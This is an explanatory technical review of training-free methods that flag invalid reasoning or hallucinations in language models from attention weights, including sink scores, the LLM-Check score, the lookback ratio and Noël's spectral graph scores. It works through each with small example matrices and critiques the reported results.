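# Detecting invalid reasoning from a language model's attention without training a classifier

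## Attention, invalid reasoning and the meaning of "training-free"

Large language models often write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can contain a step that does not follow from the text before it. The final answer is a poor guide to whether the reasoning is valid, because models sometimes reach correct answers through bad arguments. Some researchers therefore look at the model's attention weights, the numbers that set how much the model draws on each earlier piece of text while it processes the current one. The simplest method condenses these weights into one score per text and flags the text when the score crosses a threshold, without training a classifier. The most direct test of this approach on reasoning is Noël's *Geometry of Reason* (2026), which uses formal mathematical proofs. Most related work concerns wrong answers or invented facts, which are different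 from invalid arguments.

### What attention weights record

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (the seven models in Noël's main experiments have between 16 and 32). Every layer adds something to each token's vector, and the running total after a given layer is that token's hidden state. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this total the residual stream and treat it as the channel through which layers pass information to one another.

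A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, through several heads that work in parallel, and the feed-forward part then processes each token on its own. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced this design. From each token's hidden state a head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The score of token j for token t is the dot product of t's query with j's key, divided by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of entries in those vectors. (Without the division, the dot products grow with dₖ and push the weights towards all or nothing.) A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum, then turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. For all tokens at once:

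A = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ + M)

The rows of Q and K are the tokens' queries and keys, and A is the attention matrix. M is the causal mask, which appears as an explicit term in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). The mask adds 0 where token j is at or before token t and minus infinity where j comes later. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so tokens give no weight to later tokens, and the entries of A above the diagonal are zero.

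Suppose the third token of a text has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the first token, the second token and itself. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Every row sums to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant, and much of the weight often falls on an attention sink, typically the marker that opens the text. Each head in each layer produces its own matrix. Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, has 28 layers of 24 heads, so it produces 672 attention matrices for a single text.

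These matrices hold only part of the computation. A head's output for token t is the attention-weighted sum of the value vectors of the tokens up to t, and another learned matrix determines how that sum enters the hidden state. Elhage and colleagues stress that which tokens a head reads from is separable from what it reads there and how it writes that information. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) point out in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that a token can receive heavy attention and contribute almost nothing if its value vector is close to zero. The feed-forward part then processes each position separately, and that layer's attention weights do not record this step. If a model has to add 7 and 5, the weights can show that a head read both numbers, but not whether the model got 12.

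Attention weights might reflect validity indirectly, and the whole approach depends on this. A head computes its queries and keys from hidden states, which already contain the output of earlier layers, including their feed-forward parts. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, certain heads attended to the right option partly because its tokens carried an internal feature that marks correct answers. When the researchers moved that feature to a wrong option, the model's answer shifted. So attention can reflect information the model has already computed about whether an answer is correct. Whether it also reflects information about logical validity is an empirical question.

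### Four labels that are easy to confuse

To test a score, a researcher needs texts that someone has marked as good or bad, and studies mark different things.

The most important label here is the invalid step, a step whose conclusion does not follow from what precedes it. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers evaluate language models for reasoning, gives this example: if Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner; Sam made dinner; so Ann had lunch. Ann may have had lunch, but the premises don't establish it. The paper argues, without testing it experimentally, that a model trained purely to continue text plausibly would produce this conclusion with the same circuits that it uses for valid ones. If that is right, attention offers little help in telling valid steps from invalid ones.

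Annotators of real solutions usually use a broader definition. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had experts find the earliest error in 3,400 cases of model-written mathematics, counting miscalculations, misapplied concepts and missing justifications as well as bad deductions. The experts stopped at the earliest error because people disagree about how to label the steps after it. If a solution wrongly computes x = 2 where x should be 3, every later step may follow correctly from the one before. Those steps are valid on the strict definition, even though they depend on the wrong value.

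A wrong final answer is much easier to detect than invalid reasoning, since it takes only an answer key. Binkowski and colleagues used a language model, with some manual review, to compare answers with reference answers for both grade-school word problems and trivia. They call the failures hallucinations, but on the word problems they measured wrong answers.

Formal mathematics also has proof checkers, programs such as Lean that verify proofs mechanically. Acceptance is strong evidence that a proof is valid, but rejection is weaker evidence of a logical fault. Noël cites a one-command proof that 2003 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. The proof is sound, but Lean rejected it because it ran out of time. Missing library imports and version mismatches also cause sound proofs to be rejected.

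A factual hallucination is a fluent claim that is false or that the source material does not support. Valid reasoning can produce one. For example, the false claim that whales lay eggs follows logically from "all mammals lay eggs" and "whales are mammals".

The labels can differ for a single line of arithmetic. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates one kind of unsound solution by cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. An answer key and a fact-checker would both pass this step, because the answer is right and 16/64 does equal 1/4. But the step is invalid, since the same cancellation wrongly turns 26/64 into 2/4.

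Correct answers reached through flawed reasoning are common on hard problems. Among solutions with correct final answers, Zheng and colleagues found an erroneous step in 3.5% on GSM8K (grade-school problems), 18.8% on MATH (competition problems), 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The solutions came from open models from 2024, and stronger models presumably do better. Mang and colleagues still found unsound reasoning behind 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini, but they had chosen the 32 questions because a small model got them right only through unsound reasoning, which inflates those rates. Outside mathematics, in *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over supplied text, 49.5% of reasoning traces with at least one unfaithful step still end in the correct answer.

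This limits what a result about wrong answers can prove. Zheng and colleagues drew equal numbers of right and wrong answers for each problem set. On their Omni-MATH sample, a detector that flagged every wrong answer and nothing else would catch 500 of the 759 flawed solutions, about 66%. On GSM8K it would catch 200 of 207, so it hardly matters there whether solutions are labelled by wrong answers or by flawed reasoning.

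Mang and colleagues had their small model answer without any reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The correct one was among them for 83% of the problems on which the model had earlier jumped to the right result without a derivation, compared with 63% of the problems it had solved in other unsound ways. They suspect memorisation, so a score that predicts right answers may partly track how familiar the problem is to the model.

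### Accuracy, AUROC and Cohen's d

Accuracy, the share of texts that a detector sorts correctly, means little without the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of always guessing the more common label. About 57% of the proofs in Noël's set are invalid, so labeling every proof invalid gives about 57% accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on valid texts and the accuracy on invalid ones, so always guessing the same label scores 50% regardless of how many texts are invalid.

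AUROC does without a threshold altogether. It is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen invalid text as more suspect than a randomly chosen valid one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Cohen's d measures the distance between the groups:

d = (mean of valid − mean of invalid) / pooled standard deviation

Its sign depends on whether valid texts score higher or lower than invalid ones, so only its size matters. By convention, a size of 0.8 or more is large.

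If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same variance, d determines the other two measures. In units of standard deviation, the group means are d apart, so the difference between a random invalid score and a random valid one has mean d and standard deviation √2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference has the correct sign, which is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The best threshold lies halfway between the means, d/2 from each, and correctly classifies a share Φ(d/2) of each group.

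| Cohen's d | AUROC = Φ(d/√2) | Best balanced accuracy = Φ(d/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 60% |
| 0.78 | 0.71 | 65% |
| 1.0 | 0.76 | 69% |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 84% |
| 3.0 | 0.98 | 93% |

The rows for d = 3.0 and d = 0.78 matter most because Noël reports effects of about 3.0 for formal proofs and about 0.78 for informal reasoning. Both are "large" or nearly so by convention, but a detector with d = 0.78 misclassifies about one text in three. The conversion is approximate because real scores are only roughly normal.

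Neither AUROC nor d depends on how rare invalid reasoning is, but the share of flags that are correct does. Suppose 5% of texts are invalid and the threshold is halfway between the two group means. About two flags in five would be correct at d = 3.0, and about one in eleven at d = 0.78.

### How much labelling "training-free" allows

"Training-free" here means that nobody fits the weights of a classifier, though the method may still use labelled examples. Noël's rule compares one score at one layer with a threshold, and someone has to choose the score, the layer, the threshold and whether high or low scores count as suspect. Studies differ in how many of these choices depend on labels.

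In the strictest version of "training-free", no choice in the method depends on labels. Binkowski and colleagues include one such method, AttentionScore, among their baselines. It averages the logarithm of each token's attention weight on itself, and they computed AUROC directly on the raw values. Such a score can rank texts without labels, but flagging them requires a cutoff, and a sensible one is hard to set without some examples of each kind of text.

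Calibrating only the threshold is a small departure from that. The score, layer and direction are fixed in advance, and a few dozen labelled texts set a single number, which leaves little room for a good result by chance.

A search over scores and layers leaves much more room for a good result by chance. Noël considers five scores at each of 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B, which makes 160 candidates before the choice of direction. If all 160 were worthless and independent, and a researcher tried them on 25 valid and 25 invalid texts, the best would still be likely to reach an AUROC of around 0.72 by chance. Scores from neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller, but the best score still needs to be tested on examples that weren't used to select it.

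A trained probe goes further still, because it learns a separate weight for every input. The probe that Binkowski and colleagues propose takes 6,720 attention-derived numbers per text from Llama-3.2-3B. Their experiments also show the effect of training fairly clearly. They trained a logistic regression on tokens' attention weights to themselves, the same kind of input that AttentionScore averages. Its AUROC for detecting wrong or hallucinated answers was higher than AttentionScore's in all 28 combinations of model and dataset, by between 0.04 and 0.15. On GSM8K with Llama-3.2-3B, it rose from 0.743 to 0.819.

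The gap looks smaller on formal proofs. Noël reports an AUROC of 0.923 for one of his scores with no labels and 0.962 after calibration on 50 labels. A linear probe that he trained on 363 labels reached 0.949, and an outside hallucination probe trained on millions of labels reached 0.981. Moving a threshold cannot change AUROC, so the improvement after calibration must come from something else, presumably a better choice of layer. The paper's abstract claims 98% of the supervised AUROC "with zero labels", but in the paper's table the version calibrated on 50 labels reaches 98% and the version with no labels reaches 94%.

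### What the method offers and what it needs

Much of the method's appeal is that it takes little computation. The text goes through the model once, with the software set to return attention weights. Noël puts the extra computation at 50 to 200 milliseconds per proof on a data-centre GPU, on top of 1.5 to 3 seconds for the pass itself. The method doesn't require sampling several answers and comparing them, or looking anything up.

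The other advantage is that nobody has to label individual steps, which is slow work and often leads to disagreement. Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematics, gave them reference solutions and assigned at least three to each case. They still discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three out of five annotators agreed. A method that needs 50 labels on whole proofs, or none, avoids most of this work. A proof checker avoids it too, but only for proofs in a formal language, and language models mostly reason in ordinary prose.

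The method requires access to a model's parameters and full attention matrices, which companies that offer a model only through an interface do not normally expose. An open model can be used instead to read text that another model or a person wrote. Noël in effect did this by passing the same proofs, some written by humans and some by a model, through all seven of his models. Binkowski and colleagues instead recorded each model's attention on its own answers. When a model reads text it did not write, the score describes how that model processed the text, which may not match how the author produced it.

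Memory is the other constraint. An attention matrix has one entry for every pair of tokens. For a text of 1,000 tokens, Llama-3.2-3B produces 672 matrices of a million entries each, which take up about 1.3 gigabytes at two bytes per entry if the software keeps them all. A text ten times as long needs a hundred times as much memory. Fast implementations of attention never store the full matrix, and Binkowski and colleagues note that an efficient version of their detector would need specialised code to avoid storing it too.

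## Scores computed directly from attention weights

Scores built from attention weights differ mainly in which entries of the attention matrix they use. A row shows where one token's attention goes, a column shows how much attention one token receives, and the diagonal shows how much each token attends to itself. The detectors in this section target hallucinations or wrong answers, so none of the results below measures how well they detect invalid steps.

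Two small matrices make the differences concrete. Each covers three tokens:

- A has rows (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5).
- B has rows (1, 0, 0), (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0.05, 0.05).

In A, the later tokens spread their attention, while in B nearly all of it goes to the first token, which is therefore an attention sink.

### Row entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a row spreads its weight. If aₜⱼ is the weight that token t gives to token j, the entropy of row t is

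Hₜ = −Σⱼ aₜⱼ ln aₜⱼ

The entropy of token t's attention weights is 0 when all the weight falls on one token and reaches its maximum, ln t, when the t available tokens receive equal weight. The last row of A has an entropy of 1.03, close to the maximum of ln 3 = 1.10, and the last row of B has an entropy of 0.39.

A row of attention weights has low entropy when it concentrates on the relevant earlier text, but also when it concentrates on a sink, as B shows. Low entropy is therefore not a reliable sign that the model has found the relevant text. *Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) describes two failure patterns. In some hallucinated texts, attention is fixed on a few positions, and in others it is spread too thinly to carry a signal. If both occur, no single entropy threshold can detect both.

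Entropy also ignores position. Reversing the last row of A to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) leaves its entropy unchanged, although the third token now attends most to the first token. The maximum entropy increases with a token's position t, so 1.03 is nearly the highest possible value for the third token but very low for the thousandth, where the maximum is 6.9. Dividing by the maximum, ln t, corrects for this. The detectors below don't use row entropy directly, but for several of them it is also unclear whether a high or a low score suggests invalid reasoning.

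### The lookback ratio

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, studied cases where a model has the right facts in front of it, such as an article to summarise, and still writes something the article does not support. They reasoned that a model making things up would attend less to the supplied text and more to its own recent output. For each head they took the average weight on the N context tokens and the average weight on the tokens generated so far:

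lookback ratio = context average / (context average + new-token average)

Because the ratio uses the average weight per token, a long prompt does not raise it simply by being long. With 900 context tokens, 100 new ones and perfectly even attention, the context receives 90% of the total weight, but both averages are 0.001 and the ratio is 0.5.

The relevant row is the one before the token in question, since the query at that position produces the next token, as *LEMON* (2026) spells out. For the first generated token there are no new tokens to average, so *LEMON* sets that average to zero and the ratio is 1. (The formula in Binkowski and colleagues has the new-token average on top, so high values there correspond to low values in the original.)

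Suppose the first token in both A and B is the context and the other two are generated. The last row of A gives 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.33, and the last row of B gives 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05) = 0.95. B looks well grounded in its context on this measure, even though its attention goes to a sink that may carry no information.

Chuang and colleagues trained a probe on the ratio. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, so each generated token yields 1,024 ratios. They averaged each head's ratios over a span of text and fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the span was hallucinated, using labels from GPT-4o. A probe trained on question answering reached an AUROC of 0.912 on held-out question-answering spans and 0.853 on summaries. The boundaries of these spans matched the annotations, which are not available in practice. When they instead split the text into fixed chunks of eight tokens, the AUROC on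 summaries fell to 0.661.

The idea behind the lookback ratio fits summarisation better than reasoning. A good summary should draw on the article, but a sound step in a proof often draws on earlier steps, which the ratio counts as newly generated text. If the ninth step follows entirely from the seventh and eighth, its lookback ratio should be low even though the step is valid.

### The LLM-Check attention score

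AttentionScore, the raw-score baseline mentioned earlier, comes from *LLM-Check* (Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, 2024). The paper starts from the log-determinant of each attention matrix, on the view that the matrix's eigenvalues capture how the tokens interact. For a causal matrix, the log-determinant has a very simple form.

Every entry above the diagonal is zero, so the top row contains only one nonzero entry, a₁₁. Expanding the determinant along that row gives a₁₁ times the determinant of the smaller matrix that remains after deleting the first row and column. The smaller matrix is also triangular, so the same step applies again, and after T steps only the product of the diagonal entries is left. The same argument shows that the eigenvalues are the diagonal entries themselves. Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens gives

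attention score = (1/T) Σⱼ ln aⱼⱼ

which Sriramanan and colleagues average over the heads of a layer. For A the determinant is 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, its logarithm is −1.39, and the score is −0.46. For B the score is −1.77.

This score depends only on how much each token attends to itself. The last row of A could change from (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) to (0.5, 0, 0.5), so that the third token no longer attends to the second, without changing the score. In a proof, the score can reflect how much a step draws on earlier text in total, but not which premises it draws on.

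Sriramanan and colleagues treat higher scores as more suspect and flag a text when its score is at or above the threshold, so by their rule A is the suspect matrix. In their example, a passage about a television documentary is compared with a copy containing false details. The tokens around "Discovery Channel" in the true version average −6.60, compared with −5.83 for those around "National Geographic Channel" in the false one. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) also found that wrong answers scored higher, using Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote short numerical answers, shifted some of them away from the truth, and ran the model on both the correct and the shifted answers. At the largest shift, the score separated wrong from right answers with an AUROC of 0.75 for the years of historical events and 0.65 for word counts, in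 each case at the best layer.

Binkowski and colleagues, however, describe Sriramanan's team as having observed lower values for hallucinated text, the reverse of what *LLM-Check* reports. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025), which applies the score to reasoning models, also treats a weak diagonal as a possible warning sign, which would make B the suspect one. The paper's rationale is that strong self-attention suggests the model is building coherently on its previous inference.

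Either direction is plausible, since a token may be attending too little to the evidence if it attends mostly to itself, or giving its weight to an attention sink if it barely attends to itself. The direction may also vary between datasets. Dahlem and colleagues found that a related attention measure changed direction between two hallucination datasets, HaluEval and MedHallu, and concluded that a modest labelled set is needed to determine the direction and threshold. Anyone who applies the attention score to a new kind of text, such as proofs, should probably check the direction first.

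**Text length.** The score still depends partly on text length, although dividing by T is meant to remove that effect. If every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, token t gives itself a weight of 1/t, and the score is −ln(T!)/T. That is −3.64 for 100 tokens and −5.91 for 1,000, although the attention pattern is the same. Real heads do not attend evenly, but a token with more predecessors generally has its attention divided among more tokens.

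Answer length may explain an odd result from Yeats and colleagues. Besides wrong answers, they tested incomplete answers, which they cut off early, and incoherent ones, which repeat the answer several times with different numbers. Across all subjects pooled, the attention score detected incomplete answers with an AUROC of 0.83. For incoherent answers the AUROC was 0.08, so the score almost always ranked them as less suspect than correct ones. Incomplete answers are shorter than normal and incoherent ones are longer, so length alone would predict both results. Yeats and colleagues do not test this explanation. When Dahlem and colleagues controlled for length in their own attention measures, AUROC fell by as much as 0.28.

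Sriramanan and colleagues compute the score over the prompt and the response together. Because of the causal mask, the prompt's rows are identical for every response to the same prompt, so they add nothing to a comparison between responses. Including them also makes differences between responses smaller. With 900 prompt tokens and 100 response tokens, a difference in the final average is a tenth of what it would be if the average covered only the response.

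**Performance as a raw score.** Sriramanan and colleagues trained nothing, but they used labels to choose the layer. On 167 pairs of passages with and without hallucinations, they report an AUROC of 0.723 for layer 21, the best of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the sound passages, the score caught 15% of the hallucinated ones. Results varied a lot between layers, but as few as five pairs roughly reproduced the overall pattern, in which layers 19 to 23 did well. The score was much weaker on summaries of news articles, with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.64 depending on which model had written the summary.

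Later tests of the raw score, by overlapping teams, gave conflicting results. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.59 on question answering, which is close to guessing. For trivia questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, it reports 0.532, whereas the 2026 paper by Binkowski and colleagues reports 0.678 for the same model and dataset. The 2025 experiment sampled answers at a higher temperature (which makes word choices more random) and used a different model to judge them. Either difference might explain the gap.

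Scores are also harder to compare across subjects. When Yeats and colleagues pooled their three domains, the AUROC for the most badly wrong answers fell to 0.60, lower than in any single domain, because the typical score differed more between domains than between right and wrong answers. To correct for this without labels, they replaced the answer with each of six nearby numbers, computed the score for each version, and measured how far the original stood out from the others. For slightly wrong answers in the pooled data, this raised the attention score's AUROC from 0.55 to 0.89. The method would be hard to transfer to proofs, because a step in an argument doesn't have obvious alternatives the way a number does.

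### Sink scores and Laplacian eigenvalues

The sink score is the average attention that a token receives, computed down the token's column of the matrix. Attention sinks therefore score high. In A, the first token receives 0.5 and 0.2 from the two later tokens, an average of 0.35. In B, the average is 0.90.

The version that Binkowski and colleagues use also counts the token's attention to itself:

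sᵢ = (aᵢᵢ + aᵢ₊₁,ᵢ + … + a_Tᵢ) / (T − i + 1)

(The denominator in their paper is T − i, which would be zero for the last token. The formula here divides by the number of tokens that can attend to token i, as in the 2025 paper.) Since the first token can attend only to itself, its own contribution is always 1, and the averages rise to 0.57 for A and 0.93 for B.

Binkowski and colleagues use these scores in a probe called SinkProbe. For each head, they sort the sink scores and keep the k largest, then pass the values from all heads to a logistic regression. Sorting discards the tokens' identity and position, so the probe depends only on how strongly the top sinks attract attention. The largest sink is almost always in the prompt and is usually the marker that opens the text. The smaller ones are often in the model's answer, especially on word problems, and tend to be spaces, punctuation or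 formatting. Detection improved markedly as k increased from 2 to 5, so sinks other than the opening marker also matter.

When trained with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero, the probe for trivia-style questions from the NQ-Open dataset kept only 204 of 6,720 inputs on Llama-3.2-3B. This suggests a detector could work with a small set of heads, but this set was chosen using labels. Some methods look for useful heads without labels. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) cites one, *Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (RAUQ).

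Sink scores also explain an earlier method, LapEigvals, which Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues introduced in 2025. It treats the attention matrix as a graph in which tokens are nodes and attention weights are edges. They suspected that hallucinations involve a bottleneck in the flow of information, and the graph Laplacian, the matrix of node degrees minus edge weights, is a standard tool for finding bottlenecks:

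L = D − A

D is the diagonal matrix of the nodes' degrees. A node's degree is normally the sum of its edge weights. Here, the degree of token i is the sum of column i of the attention matrix divided by the number of tokens that can attend to token i, which equals sᵢ. The method uses columns because every row sums to 1, so row sums would give every token the same degree.

D is diagonal and A is lower triangular, so L is lower triangular too. By the argument that reduced the determinant to the diagonal, its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries:

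λᵢ = sᵢ − aᵢᵢ

Each eigenvalue is a token's sink score minus its attention to itself. The eigenvalues are −0.43, −0.10 and 0 for A, and −0.07, −0.03 and 0 for B. The last one is always 0 because only the last token can attend to the last token, so its sink score equals its self-attention. This shortcut doesn't work if you symmetrise the matrix first, as Noël does, because the matrix is then no longer triangular.

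Neither paper discusses how the subtraction affects the first token. Its self-attention is always 1, so its eigenvalue is s₁ − 1, which can't rise above zero however strong the sink is. SinkProbe ranks that token first, while LapEigvals, which also keeps the largest values, may rank it below tokens that receive far less attention. Both methods pass their values to a logistic regression, and neither paper tests a single sink score or eigenvalue with a fixed threshold.

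### Topological divergence between prompt and response

Like the lookback ratio, TOHA (Bazarova et al., 2025) is based on the assumption that a response should be grounded in its prompt. As Binkowski and colleagues describe it, the method converts the attention aᵢⱼ between two tokens into a distance, dᵢⱼ = 1 − aᵢⱼ, so stronger attention means a shorter distance. It then merges all the prompt tokens into one node and finds the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every response token to the prompt, directly or through other response tokens. The score is the total length of this tree, and a high score means that the response is only loosely connected to the prompt.

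The first token is again the prompt. In A, the second token is 0.5 from the prompt, the third is 0.8 from the prompt, and the two are 0.7 from each other. The tree with the smallest total distance links the second token to the prompt and the third to the second, for a total of 1.2. In B, both response tokens are 0.1 from the prompt, so the total is 0.2.

Unlike the lookback ratio, this score counts indirect grounding. In A, the third token reaches the prompt through the second, much as a late step in a proof depends on the premises through earlier steps. In principle, this makes the score somewhat better suited to reasoning. However, merging the prompt tokens keeps only the shortest link from each response token to any of them. If the opening marker is a strong sink and counts as part of the prompt, every response token has a short link to the prompt, whatever the prompt contains. In their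 comparison, Binkowski and colleagues use this score, too, as an input to a logistic regression.

### Do all these scores measure sinks?

Binkowski and colleagues argue that attention sinks underlie most of these methods. Their argument is strongest for LapEigvals, where the sink score appears in the formula. Sinks also tend to affect the attention score, because when later tokens put a lot of weight on a sink, less is left for self-attention and the diagonal entries shrink. But the diagonal can also shrink without a dominant sink. For example, a last row of (0.475, 0.475, 0.05) has the same self-attention as the last row of B but divides the remaining weight equally between two tokens. In TOHA, sinks create short distances, so they tend to appear in the tree.

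The lookback ratio has no algebraic link to sink scores, as Binkowski and colleagues acknowledge. The two are related only because each row of attention weights sums to 1, so more weight on a sink leaves less for the other tokens. A sink among the generated tokens lowers the original ratio and makes the text look ungrounded, while a sink in the prompt raises it, even though the model may be using very little of the prompt's content.

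The worked matrices show how much this matters:

| Score | A | B | Suspect matrix | Use in the work discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of last row | 1.03 | 0.39 | No fixed direction | None |
| Lookback ratio of last row | 0.33 | 0.95 | A | Probe |
| LLM-Check attention score | −0.46 | −1.77 | A in *LLM-Check*, B in later descriptions | Raw, with a chosen layer |
| Attention from later tokens to the first | 0.35 | 0.90 | B, if strong sinks are a bad sign | Probe, with self-attention included |
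| Topological divergence | 1.2 | 0.2 | A | Probe |

Even if all of these scores track attention sinks, the same sink counts as evidence of valid reasoning under some scores and of invalid reasoning under others. A trained probe can handle this because it learns from labels which of the two a high value in a particular head indicates. In a raw score, a high value always counts the same way, and averaging over heads can cancel out signals that point in different directions.

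The experimental support for the sink account is suggestive. SinkProbe had the highest AUROC for detecting wrong or hallucinated answers in 23 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, but most of its leads were small. On trivia questions with Llama-3.2-3B, it scored 0.835 and topological divergence scored 0.827, a gap smaller than the variation between test folds. The methods would be expected to perform similarly if they share a signal, but different signals could also produce similar results.

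Sinks also appear in correct text, so it is unclear why they should be related to errors. A common view is that they are useful because a head with nothing relevant to fetch can put its weight on a token with a tiny value vector, which leaves the hidden state almost unchanged. Suppose the first token in B has a value vector of length 0.1 and the second has one of length 4. In the last row, the first contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second contributes 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, so the second token has more than twice the effect with only 5% of the attention.

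Binkowski and colleagues propose that detection depends on unusual sinks, which have large value vectors as well as high attention and therefore change the computation. They think hallucination involves a shift from using the input broadly to relying on a compressed summary and on what the model learned in training. To test part of this, they compared the length of the attention output in hallucinated and correct answers at the tokens their probe relied on. In Llama-3.2-3B, the difference peaked in the middle layers, where the probe's weights were also largest, but the two did not match in some other layers. This is indirect evidence about the value vectors, because the length of the attention output also depends on the attention weights.

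The link between sinks and hallucinations is also only a correlation, and Binkowski and colleagues say it does not show that sinks cause hallucinations. An unfamiliar question, for example, might cause both stronger sinks and more mistakes. The researchers suggest disabling particular heads or otherwise weakening the sinks and checking whether the model hallucinates less, but leave that experiment to future work.

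## Scores computed from attention treated as a graph

The LapEigvals method of Binkowski and colleagues passes graph eigenvalues to a trained probe. Noël also turns attention into a graph, but he compares a single score with a threshold. He makes the graph undirected and merges all the heads in a layer, and most of his scores combine attention with the tokens' hidden states. His labels mark whether formal proofs are valid rather than whether outputs contain hallucinations or wrong answers.

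### Building the graph

The model processes the proof once. From each layer, the software keeps the attention matrix of every head and the hidden states, which form a matrix X with one row per token.

The causal mask makes an attention matrix lopsided, but the standard tools for analysing graphs need a symmetric one. Noël therefore averages each attention matrix with its transpose, the same matrix with rows and columns swapped:

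W = (A + Aᵀ) / 2

The weight of the edge between two tokens is then half the attention that the later token gives the earlier one, and the graph no longer records which token was attending. Averaging W over a layer's heads gives a single matrix, W̄.

In the example matrix A from the previous section, the third token's attention weights on the first and second tokens are 0.2 and 0.3, so its edges to them weigh 0.1 and 0.15. The edge between the first and second tokens weighs 0.25. In B, both edges to the first token weigh 0.45, and the edge between the second and third tokens weighs 0.025.

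The next step forms the graph Laplacian, as LapEigvals does, but from the symmetrised matrix:

L = D − W̄

Here a token's degree is the sum of its row in W̄. A token's attention to itself appears in both D and W̄ and cancels out, so L depends only on attention between different tokens. For B, the rows of L are (0.9, −0.45, −0.45), (−0.45, 0.475, −0.025) and (−0.45, −0.025, 0.475).

An eigenvector of L assigns one number to each token, and its eigenvalue measures how sharply those numbers differ between strongly connected tokens. B has three:

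| Eigenvalue | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| 1.35 | 0.82 | −0.41 | −0.41 |

Researchers in graph signal processing, the field these methods come from, call the eigenvalues frequencies, by analogy with sound. The lowest frequency is always 0, and its eigenvector has the same value for every token. The highest frequency in B belongs to the eigenvector that contrasts the sink with the two tokens attached to it.

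Finally, Noël projects the hidden states onto the eigenvectors, which are the columns of a matrix U:

X̂ = UᵀX

The energy at frequency λₘ, written eₘ, is the squared length of row m of X̂. The energies add up to the total squared length of the hidden states, so the graph only determines how that total is divided among the frequencies. Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses one per token. If the three tokens in B have hidden states of 3, 1 and 2, the energies are 12, 0.5 and 1.5, which add up to 3² + 1² + 2² = 14.

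### The scores and the threshold

The Fiedler value is the second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂, which is 0.50 for B. It is 0 if the graph consists of separate pieces, and it rises as the graph becomes harder to cut in two. More precisely, splitting N tokens into groups of p and q requires cutting edges with a total weight of at least λ₂pq/N.

Dirichlet energy measures how much the hidden states of connected tokens differ:

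E = Σᵢ<ⱼ W̄ᵢⱼ ‖Xᵢ − Xⱼ‖² = Σₘ λₘeₘ

Low energy means that tokens with strong attention between them have similar hidden states. In the example, the edges contribute 0.45 × 2² + 0.45 × 1² + 0.025 × 1² = 2.275. Computing the energy from the frequencies gives the same total, 0.5 × 0.5 + 1.35 × 1.5 = 2.275.

The energy grows with the size of the hidden states, so Noël also defines a rescaled version:

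smoothness = 1 − E / (λ_N ‖X‖²)

Here λ_N is the largest eigenvalue and ‖X‖² is the total squared length of the hidden states. Their product is the highest energy that hidden states of that size could have on that graph. The example has a smoothness of 1 − 2.275 / (1.35 × 14) = 0.88.

The high-frequency energy ratio, or HFER, is the share of energy in the upper half of the frequencies:

HFER = Σₘ>N/2 eₘ / Σₘ eₘ

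With three tokens, the upper half is the second and third frequencies, so the example has an HFER of 2/14 = 0.14. A low value means the hidden states vary gradually across the graph.

Spectral entropy measures how widely the energy is spread over the frequencies. If pₘ is the share of energy at frequency m, then

spectral entropy = −Σₘ pₘ ln pₘ

This gives 0.49 in the example. Bao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations*, reuse three of Noël's scores and report the exponential of this one, which is easier to interpret. Here it is 1.6, so the energy is about as spread out as if divided equally among 1.6 frequencies. Spectral entropy measures how hidden-state energy is distributed across frequencies. Noël describes a high value as a sign of more uniform attention, but that description fits row entropy instead.

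The last step is the threshold rule described earlier, which compares one score at one layer with a cutoff chosen from labelled proofs.

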